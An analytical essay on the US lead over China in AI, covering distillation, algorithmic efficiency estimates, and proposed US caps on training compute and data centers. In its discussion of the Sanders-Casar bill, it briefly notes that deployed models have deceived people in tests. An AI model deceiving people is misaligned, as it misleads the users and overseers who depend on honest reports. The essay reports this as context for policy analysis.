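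American companies have made distillation harder in 2026, which is a rough test of how much it matters. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, verify customers more strictly and share information with one another. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

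The US government has mostly issued warnings about distillation. According to ASIS International, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers appear to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in September, but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

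The safeguards seem to have had some effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on overseas computing power could push the launch into 2027.

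If that account is right, the safeguards alone delayed Z.ai by a month or two, which is less than one would expect if distillation were the core of the company's work. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one source and concerns one model, and the safeguards are far from complete. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distill. Tom's Hardware reports that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models.

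Anthropic's essay *2028* implies a much larger effect. It puts the US lead at the time of writing at "at least several months" and argues that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and China's illicit or indirect access to American chips. The essay does not separate the effects of these two measures and gives no calculation for the estimate.

### Researchers who change employers, and theft

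Experienced researchers who change companies bring knowledge of which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, moved to ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. Such moves could save a developer months on a particular problem, but there is no good count of them, and much higher pay at American companies draws researchers away from Chinese ones.

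DeepSeek's staffing suggests that a Chinese developer can get close to the frontier without hiring many people from American companies. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

Stealing a frontier model's weights could close the gap much faster. The thief would have all the model's abilities at once, provided they had the chips to run it. CNN reports that Google's security researchers see hackers increasingly targeting AI models and source code. But the distillation accusations concern models' answers and do not include a claim that a Chinese developer has obtained an American company's secret weights.

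The evidence for the theft of methods is firmer. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies, of stealing documents about the hardware and software in Google's AI data centers. It is not known how much such thefts have helped Chinese developers, and successful thefts may never become public.

The Commerce Department's November rule removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that control, so the change probably has little immediate effect on legal transfers of weights. Companies with closed models also have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret.

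### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of almost 3 per year. Predicting text is the goal of pre-training, so this rate leaves out most of what developers have gained from post-training.

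In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of general capability falls about sixfold a year, including gains from post-training. The range runs from 1, which would mean methods did not improve at all, to 50, which would mean they improved as much in a year as they would in three and a half years at Ho's rate. It is so wide partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and because they added compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

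The same month, a researcher at MIRI studied catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls for later developers once one developer has reached it. He put this rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

This rate is higher partly because it counts only the follower's own training run. If the follower distills a stronger model, the calculation leaves out the compute that went into that model, so the saving looks like a better method. Benchmark tuning has a similar effect because it makes a small model look as capable as a larger one. A follower could therefore cut its compute 16-fold in a year while the best methods for reaching new capabilities improved only threefold.

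These rates help explain why a sevenfold disadvantage in computing power leaves China only months behind. The follower's stock of chips grows while the compute it needs for the leader's old capability falls:

lag in years = log(7) / (log(3.3) + log(yearly efficiency gain))

In the formula, 7 is the US advantage in computing power and 3.3 is the yearly growth in computing power. The formula assumes that this growth is the same in both countries, that both use the same share of their chips for training, and that the follower benefits from better methods immediately.

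| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time for needed compute to fall tenfold | Calculated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| MIRI researcher, low | 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| MIRI researcher, high | 60-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

If methods did not improve, the lag would be about 20 months. Steady improvement shared by both countries reduces it to eight or ten months, close to the upper end of the measured range of four to nine months. Distillation and the other advantages of following need to account for only the remaining few months of the reduction.

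The result depends on the sevenfold ratio, though. Luong gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, almost four times Epoch AI's figures for other leading Chinese models of 2025 but only about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If actual training runs differ by a factor of about 30, the calculated lags rise to between 8 and 18 months. Only the highest catch-up rate then fits the measured lag, and the advantages of following would have to be much larger.

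### What China would lose if the US frontier stopped moving

The same figures give an upper limit for the share of China's progress that depends on new American models. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and new American models can contribute only to the methods, because their release does not add to China's stock of chips. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, better methods account for 48% of progress when efficiency rises threefold a year and 60% when it rises sixfold. At the catch-up rates, they account for 70% to 77%.

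The dependent share would be that high only if every improvement in methods came from the American frontier, which is implausible because Chinese developers have invented or refined so many methods themselves. If half of the improvements came from the frontier, the share would be between about a quarter and two-fifths. A range of a quarter to a half seems reasonable, though it is a judgment.

If American training halted, Chinese developers would immediately stop getting new American models that show which ideas work and produce stronger answers to distill. MiniMax's quick switch to the latest Claude suggests that Chinese developers value the newest models most. They could still use existing American models as tools, but those tools would stop improving. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and improve its own software.

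Existing American models would remain useful to Chinese developers as long as they were ahead of China's own. A pause on training would not take them off the market, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them unless the American companies improved their safeguards. Thieves could also steal a year-old model's weights. Published research, Chinese open-weight models and China's own experiments would not depend on the American frontier. More researchers might move to China if American companies had less frontier work to offer.

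China would therefore keep many of the advantages of following until it reached the level where the US had stopped. After that, it would have to find out for itself what works, which would include trying approaches that fail. Anthropic argues in *2028* that discovering better methods takes a lot of computing power, because developers have to run many experiments. If so, China's smaller stock of chips would slow it more as a leader than it does as a follower.

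The forecast depends on how soon that slowdown would begin. If Chinese developers mainly need existing American models and the knowledge that certain methods work, a US pause would barely slow them until they had caught up. If they need a steady supply of new American models to distill and imitate, a pause would slow them within months, and the lead would last longer than its present length suggests.

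## What a US restriction on training runs would cover

How much a restriction would slow frontier AI development in the US depends on what it stops. Politicians and AI companies in the US have proposed four kinds of measures, but only one, a cap, directly limits the size of a training run.

| Measure | Very large training runs | New data centers | Release of finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to report and test | Legal | Legal | Legal once the developer complies |
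| Slower pace agreed by companies | Later or fewer, by choice | Legal | Later, by choice |
| Cap on training compute | Illegal above the cap | Legal | Depends on the law |
| Freeze on new data centers | Legal on existing chips | Illegal | Legal |

### Duties to report and test

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities and report serious problems to the government. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would add a federal testing program for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. President Trump has preferred a voluntary process, which he created by executive order in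 June 2026, for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Such duties cost little compared with a training run. In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. He reasoned that a company might spend $25 million on the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

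Alexander assumes that the US can train a model ten times as large as China's best. If costs rose 2%, it could train one about 9.8 times as large. The formula used earlier for China's lag converts this loss into about six days if computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, or about two days if methods also improve sixfold a year.

Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that many small rules could add up. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training, which by the same formula would mean a loss of three to seven months. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add far less to the cost.

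Delay is a better reason for concern than cost. If officials took a month to approve each model, American models would come out a month later, even if the tests were cheap. Developers could start training the next model while they waited, so this would delay their research less than their releases.

Some safety rules might even protect the US lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they secure unreleased models against theft, and location checks on chips would make smuggling harder.

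A reporting law can also contain stronger powers. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* discusses the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that includes an emergency shutdown authority. That authority would affect developers little until a government used it, but a shutdown could then delay them by far more than a few days. Anthropic's draft has a weaker version of this power, though auditors would work continuously with the companies.

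### A slower pace agreed by the companies

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that developers slow frontier AI development to gain "an extra year or two" to work on preventing risks. If a dangerous capability would otherwise arrive in two years, developers would have to progress at two-thirds of their present speed to delay it by one year, and at half speed to delay it by two.

A delay of a year or two is longer than the US lead of four to nine months, and Amodei treats that lead as the limit on how far the US can slow down. The US could delay that long without losing its lead only if China slowed down too, or if the US first extended its lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's *2028* calls achievable.

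A voluntary slowdown is also hard to sustain, because any company that doesn't slow down can take customers from the others. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless Congress made an exception.

Companies' earlier promises were conditional and gave little detail about when they would stop development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. It argues that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor those commitments.

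Anthropic postponed its next large pre-training run until January, which shows that a leading developer can put off its largest run without a law requiring it. But a few weeks' delay at one company is weak evidence about what would happen if every American developer stopped for a year.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. The pause matters most for the US lead because it would affect models that companies are working on now.

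According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), Sanders's proposed pause would cover AI systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train. It would therefore cap training runs at that level, which is low for 2026. GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023, and Grok 4's training is estimated at 50 times the cap.

The pause would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That could take a long time, because Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its leaders, and writing federal rules often takes more than a year. The president could also shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

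Stan reports that after the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

Existing models could probably stay in service during the pause, since it applies to development. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But the department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable systems it considered dangerous.

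It is less clear whether companies could fine-tune the models they already have (train them further on a smaller scale). On a natural reading, a pause on developing systems above 10^25 operations would forbid this, but the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention fine-tuning. If the pause covers it, a company could not retrain a model even to fix a safety problem, unless the law made an exception.

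The bill also restricts some abilities directly. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as being able to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan, by contrast, describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign. The difference matters because models already in use have deceived people in tests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has traits the bill would ban.

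Unlike a cap on compute, a ban on models with certain abilities would still apply when better methods allowed a small training run to produce a dangerous model. But developers cannot know for certain what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a cautious company might stop well short of the legal limit.

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most fields. Both versions also include systems that could disempower humanity. The change makes the permanent ban less likely to apply to models that only match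 people at many tasks.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Such severe penalties would probably deter large American companies from openly defying the pause. The bigger problem would be training runs outside the law's wording or reach.

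Some critics of the bill would accept part of it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) considers a temporary pause defensible, even for several years, but opposes a permanent ban that binds only the US. Casar says some people in the tech industry object to any mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders had introduced a different bill in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop companies from building new AI data centers, finishing those under construction, or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts whose power supply or liquid cooling suits the dense racks that AI chips need.

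The moratorium sets no limit on training runs. In a single 90-day run, Colossus 2, the largest American data center, could perform about 370 times as many operations as the superintelligence bill's threshold allows. American developers could therefore keep training very large models under the moratorium, but they would eventually run short of chips for still larger ones.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a way to share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let local communities reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Disagreement in Congress over any of these conditions could keep the moratorium in force for years.

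S. 4214 also orders the Commerce Department to ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban covers hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, including chips and the computers, storage and networking equipment that contain them. Very few countries, if any, would be exempt, since a comparable law would have to deal with jobs and wealth as well as safety. Even close allies such as Britain and Japan could lose access to American AI chips.

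The export ban would make it much harder for American companies to build abroad what they could not build at home. It would also end legal chip sales to Chinese buyers, but it would not stop Huawei from making its own chips, so China could keep adding computing power while the US could not.

### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the elections and that both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee afterward. In April, LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the data center bill and no action on it since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. When Sanders announced the bill, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez planned to introduce a House version, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

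Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar said before the elections that their superintelligence bill should be a top priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But Trump told the United Nations in September that the US would "only encourage superintelligence." He could veto a pause, and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. A federal pause therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or a serious incident shifts opinion in both parties.

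Local limits on data centers are more popular. According to a count Landes cites, voters passed about 33 measures restricting data centers, out of roughly 45 measures on midterm ballots. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of how much they support stopping AI research.

### What a cap would have to count

A law that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP would have to specify which stages of training count, because developers now build a model in many stages. California's SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for its reporting duties, counts the compute from the original training run together with that from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. Without a similar rule, a cap would miss most post-training.

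Reinforcement learning is difficult to count because the model produces much of its own training material. It attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while learning from it takes about 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth:

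writing: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

learning: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

A law that counted only the learning would miss 77% of the computation.

A cap on training compute could count each fine-tuning run separately or add it to the model's total. Suppose a model is trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then receives ten updates of 10^24 FLOP each. Every run is below a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but the total is 1.9 × 10^25. Adding up the runs would close this loophole, but then even a tiny safety update to an older model that already exceeds the cap would count as training above it.

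The law could exempt small updates if it set the limit low enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That limit may be reasonable for deciding who has to file documents, but it would be far too generous as an exemption from a cap. A third of Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 times the threshold in the superintelligence bill.

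If the law ignored the computation used to produce synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), a developer could get around the cap by training a small model on a large existing model's answers. But counting all the computation that went into the older model would put many small models over the cap, since the web is now full of AI-written text. A workable compromise would be to count the computation a developer uses to generate data for its own model, though the developer would still benefit from the older model's training without having it count toward the cap.

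Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Suppose a company trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, and trains each with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a different subject. The total for each copy is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the cap. The total for the merged model is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the law counts the shared base once, 2.1 × 10^25 if it counts the base three times, and close to zero if it counts only the merging.

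The accounts of the superintelligence bill cited here give its threshold but don't explain how it would apply in any of these cases. The new department could settle them in its rules, but the pause would start before those rules existed. Companies would have to guess which runs were covered, at the risk of prison terms, and would probably avoid borderline runs. S. 4214 avoids the problem because it regulates buildings and hardware.

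### Finding runs that developers split up

A developer could evade a cap by dividing a run into stages, spreading it over several data centers, or renting chips under different company names. The lower the cap, the easier this is. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A 20-megawatt data center as efficient as Colossus 2 could hold about 25,000 such chips and reach that total in 12 days. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so if the cap were set there, inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites.

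Developers can train a model across distant sites, though training is slower because the chips have to exchange updates over ordinary networks. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. Training it on 1 trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, less than a hundredth of the superintelligence bill's threshold. Much larger distributed runs are probably feasible, but they would need thousands of chips, and many people would have to know about the runs.

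Power use can reveal a large data center, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training one model, training several, or running models for customers. Inspectors would also need records from cloud companies, logs from the chips, and access to the developers' files. Employees who report violations could be just as important.

The superintelligence bill would have the new department monitor frontier models at every stage of their life cycle, which could include such checks. S. 4214 provides for subpoenas, inspections and quarterly public reports on each AI data center. The reports would cover energy, water, noise and wages, among other things, but not the number of chips or the training runs they are used for. The reports could help enforce the building freeze but would do little to enforce a cap.

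### Moving training abroad

American companies own or rent data centers in many countries, and a developer in California can start a training run in Malaysia without shipping anything. A developer with sole use of the DayOne Nusajaya campus there, which has about 280,000 H100 equivalents, could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in roughly a day.

American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the US unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes penalties for anyone who tries to circumvent the pause, which might apply to an executive who orders a training run from an American office. But it does not mention data centers abroad or foreign subsidiaries. To reliably prevent companies from avoiding the restriction by training abroad, the law would have to cover American companies and the firms they control wherever they train, as well as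 models they buy from a foreign partner.

S. 4214 would restrict where new hardware goes, but it would not restrict remote use. An American company could keep training on its existing chips in Malaysia, or rent someone else's. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centers covers some rentals, but it is meant to keep restricted chips from China, not to limit what American companies train.

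Researchers could also move abroad. S. 4214 has no provision on staff, and the sponsors' summary of the superintelligence bill mentions none. The US could restrict the work its citizens do abroad without the extreme step of banning them from leaving. Since 2022, it has required Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, and Congress could write a similar rule for training above a cap. Foreign researchers make up a large part of the American AI workforce, and such a rule would be much harder to apply to those who returned home.

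The US would probably lose few people during a short pause, because most would expect their old work to resume. It would lose more during a pause of several years, particularly if a foreign government offered both chips and high pay. Even a few dozen experienced people could save a foreign developer many failed experiments.

A cap would also free the chips that companies had set aside for large training runs. The companies could use many of them to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If demand was too low, they might rent the chips to foreign developers or sell them. A cap that covered everyone in the US would stop a foreign customer from training above it in an American data center, but the customer could still buy the chips and train elsewhere.

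Selling the freed chips to China would damage the US lead the most. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed large exports. These projections concern new chips, but the same reasoning applies to used ones. Where the freed chips go could affect the lead more than the exact level of the cap.

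S. 4214's export ban also covers hardware transferred within a foreign country or from one country to another. The superintelligence bill would make it US policy to pursue export controls, but until the government adopted new ones, owners of idle chips could sell them wherever existing rules allow.

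## How much US progress would continue under a restriction

A cap on training compute would prevent developers from training larger models. They could still make AI more capable by improving their methods in smaller runs, running existing models for longer on each task, building better software around those models, and training narrow systems for a single field. US progress under a cap would depend mainly on whether the law also banned fine-tuning and whether developers could keep finding better methods without very large runs.

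### What a cap leaves open

The superintelligence bill's cap of 10^25 FLOP is very high for an experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single run at the cap would use about 250,000 times as much. Experiments also use most of companies' research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

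Existing models can do more when given more computation per task, for example to reason at greater length or to make many attempts and keep the best. This is an expensive substitute for training. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using roughly 10 to 90 times as much computation on every task. They warn that the underlying estimates are out of date.

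Developers can give a model better tools without any training. For example, they can connect it to a search engine, let it run and test its own programs, or have several copies divide up a job and check each other's work.

Narrow systems often take very little compute to train. AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and training it took less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP. A narrow system could still be dangerous, for instance if it helped someone design a virus. A cap on compute would not prevent that, although the superintelligence bill's separate ban on certain abilities might.

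Fine-tuning is the largest opening. If the law counted each run separately, a company could take a model that it had trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and add 10^25 FLOP of post-training, about three times as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. A ban on fine-tuning models above the cap would close this route and narrow the others:

| Route | Cap alone | Cap and a ban on fine-tuning larger models |
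|---|---|---|
| Post-training of existing large models | Open, up to the cap for each run | Closed |
| Better methods tested in small runs | Open | Open, but only for new models below the cap |
| More computation at the time of use | Open | Open, but developers could not train large models to use it better |
| Better tools around existing models | Open | Open, but developers could not train large models to use the tools |
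| Narrow systems | Open | Open, unless the developer starts from a large model |

Under such a ban, the best American models would keep roughly their present abilities until a model trained below the cap overtook them. In the meantime, better tools and more time to compute would improve them somewhat.

### How long capped models would take to catch up

Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published figure for a training run, is 50 times the proposed cap. A capped run could produce an equally capable model once better methods had cut the necessary compute by a factor of 50:

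time in years = log(50) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

The time counts from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, because methods have been improving since then.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to match Grok 4 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | Early 2029 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | Autumn 2027 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 years | End of 2026 |

If the largest newer model took 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, the ratio would be 200, and matching that model would take 4.8, 3.0 or 1.9 years from its release.

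The 16-fold catch-up rate could apply to American companies under a cap, because they could distill their own large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation would help only until the capped models had matched the old ones. After that, developers would need new methods, and a three- to sixfold rate is a better guide.

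The same rates give an estimate of how fast the capped models would improve. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency from better methods has the same effect. The capped models would then improve by about 7 points a year if efficiency triples each year, and by about 12 if it grows sixfold.

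The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year. If their training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's computing power has, that growth should account for about 8 of those points. The other 6 or so would come from better methods, which is close to what the threefold rate would give. Under a cap, American developers would therefore progress at about half their current speed if their methods kept improving as before.

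Researchers measured all of these efficiency rates while developers were also training larger and larger models, so the rates may not hold under a cap. If large runs make new methods valuable, or if developers need them to learn which methods work, a cap would reduce the efficiency gains as well.

### Whether better methods depend on large runs

Barnett found that many algorithmic innovations took little compute to develop. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much compute each took to develop. A quarter needed almost none. If researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight H100 chips, they could still have developed about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

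The compute required is rising about 2.5-fold a year, however, and on that trend the typical innovation would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, still only a tenth of the proposed cap. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies keep secret. They therefore understate the compute the innovations took, though researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it.

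Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent methods, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested examples of both in small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and matched the older methods only as the models grew. The study concludes that limits on hardware can slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. However, it classes the transformer and mixture of experts, two of the most important advances, as compute-dependent.

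*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that progress depends on scale. To find where the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from, the team began with a small transformer, swapped out its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from the separate results.

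The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives the following savings:

| Change | Factor saved in training compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
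| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas was really two old ideas becoming more useful as training runs got larger. The transformer alone accounts for 72%, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited it with about 20%. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulation, could substantially slow improvements in methods. Developers would lose some of the gains from methods they already have, and might never discover methods whose benefits appear only in large runs.

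Epoch AI takes this result seriously but doubts that it explains everything. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extend to scales about 100,000 times larger. Models also improved in the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 article, although training compute grew little. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than scale would.

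*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the role of data. Patel and Han trained small models that paired designs and training text from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap, since they can compare collections of text in small runs. But careful selection may matter less for large models, and the supply of text on the web is limited.

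In these experiments, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a capped model would take almost nine years to match Grok 4. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because the experiments were a million times smaller and left out post-training and synthetic data.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much closer link between compute and methods. In their model, progress in methods depends only on how much compute goes into experiments. If total research compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. They estimate that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half of the time in 2033 if OpenAI's compute growth slows toward 2030, as the company projects, instead of in 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate.

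In this model, a cap on the size of single training runs would slow progress less than a general shortage of chips would. Final training runs would stop growing, but companies could still put more chips into experiments every year, so progress would slow but not stop.

Researchers would also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that recent methods may favor large runs because companies have been planning them. A company that could not exceed 10^25 FLOP for years would have good reason to look for methods that work well at that size.

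Under a cap at 10^25 FLOP, developers would keep the gains the transformer has already contributed, because the cap is hundreds of times above the 2023 scale in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. They would lose the further gains from larger runs and could not test new ideas at those larger scales. A reasonable guess is that efficiency would improve two- to threefold a year. That would add about 4.5 to 7 ECI points a year, a third to a half of the current rate.

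### AI systems that do AI research

AI models could raise that speed by doing more of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has so far found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would become self-sustaining. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Progress accelerates without additional people or training compute if

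return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. At that return, one additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least 15%.

The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the effect of each point seems to be increasing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but could become so soon.

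The margin depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to just over 9%, almost exactly the current estimate. The lack of a visible acceleration is not conclusive either, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up.

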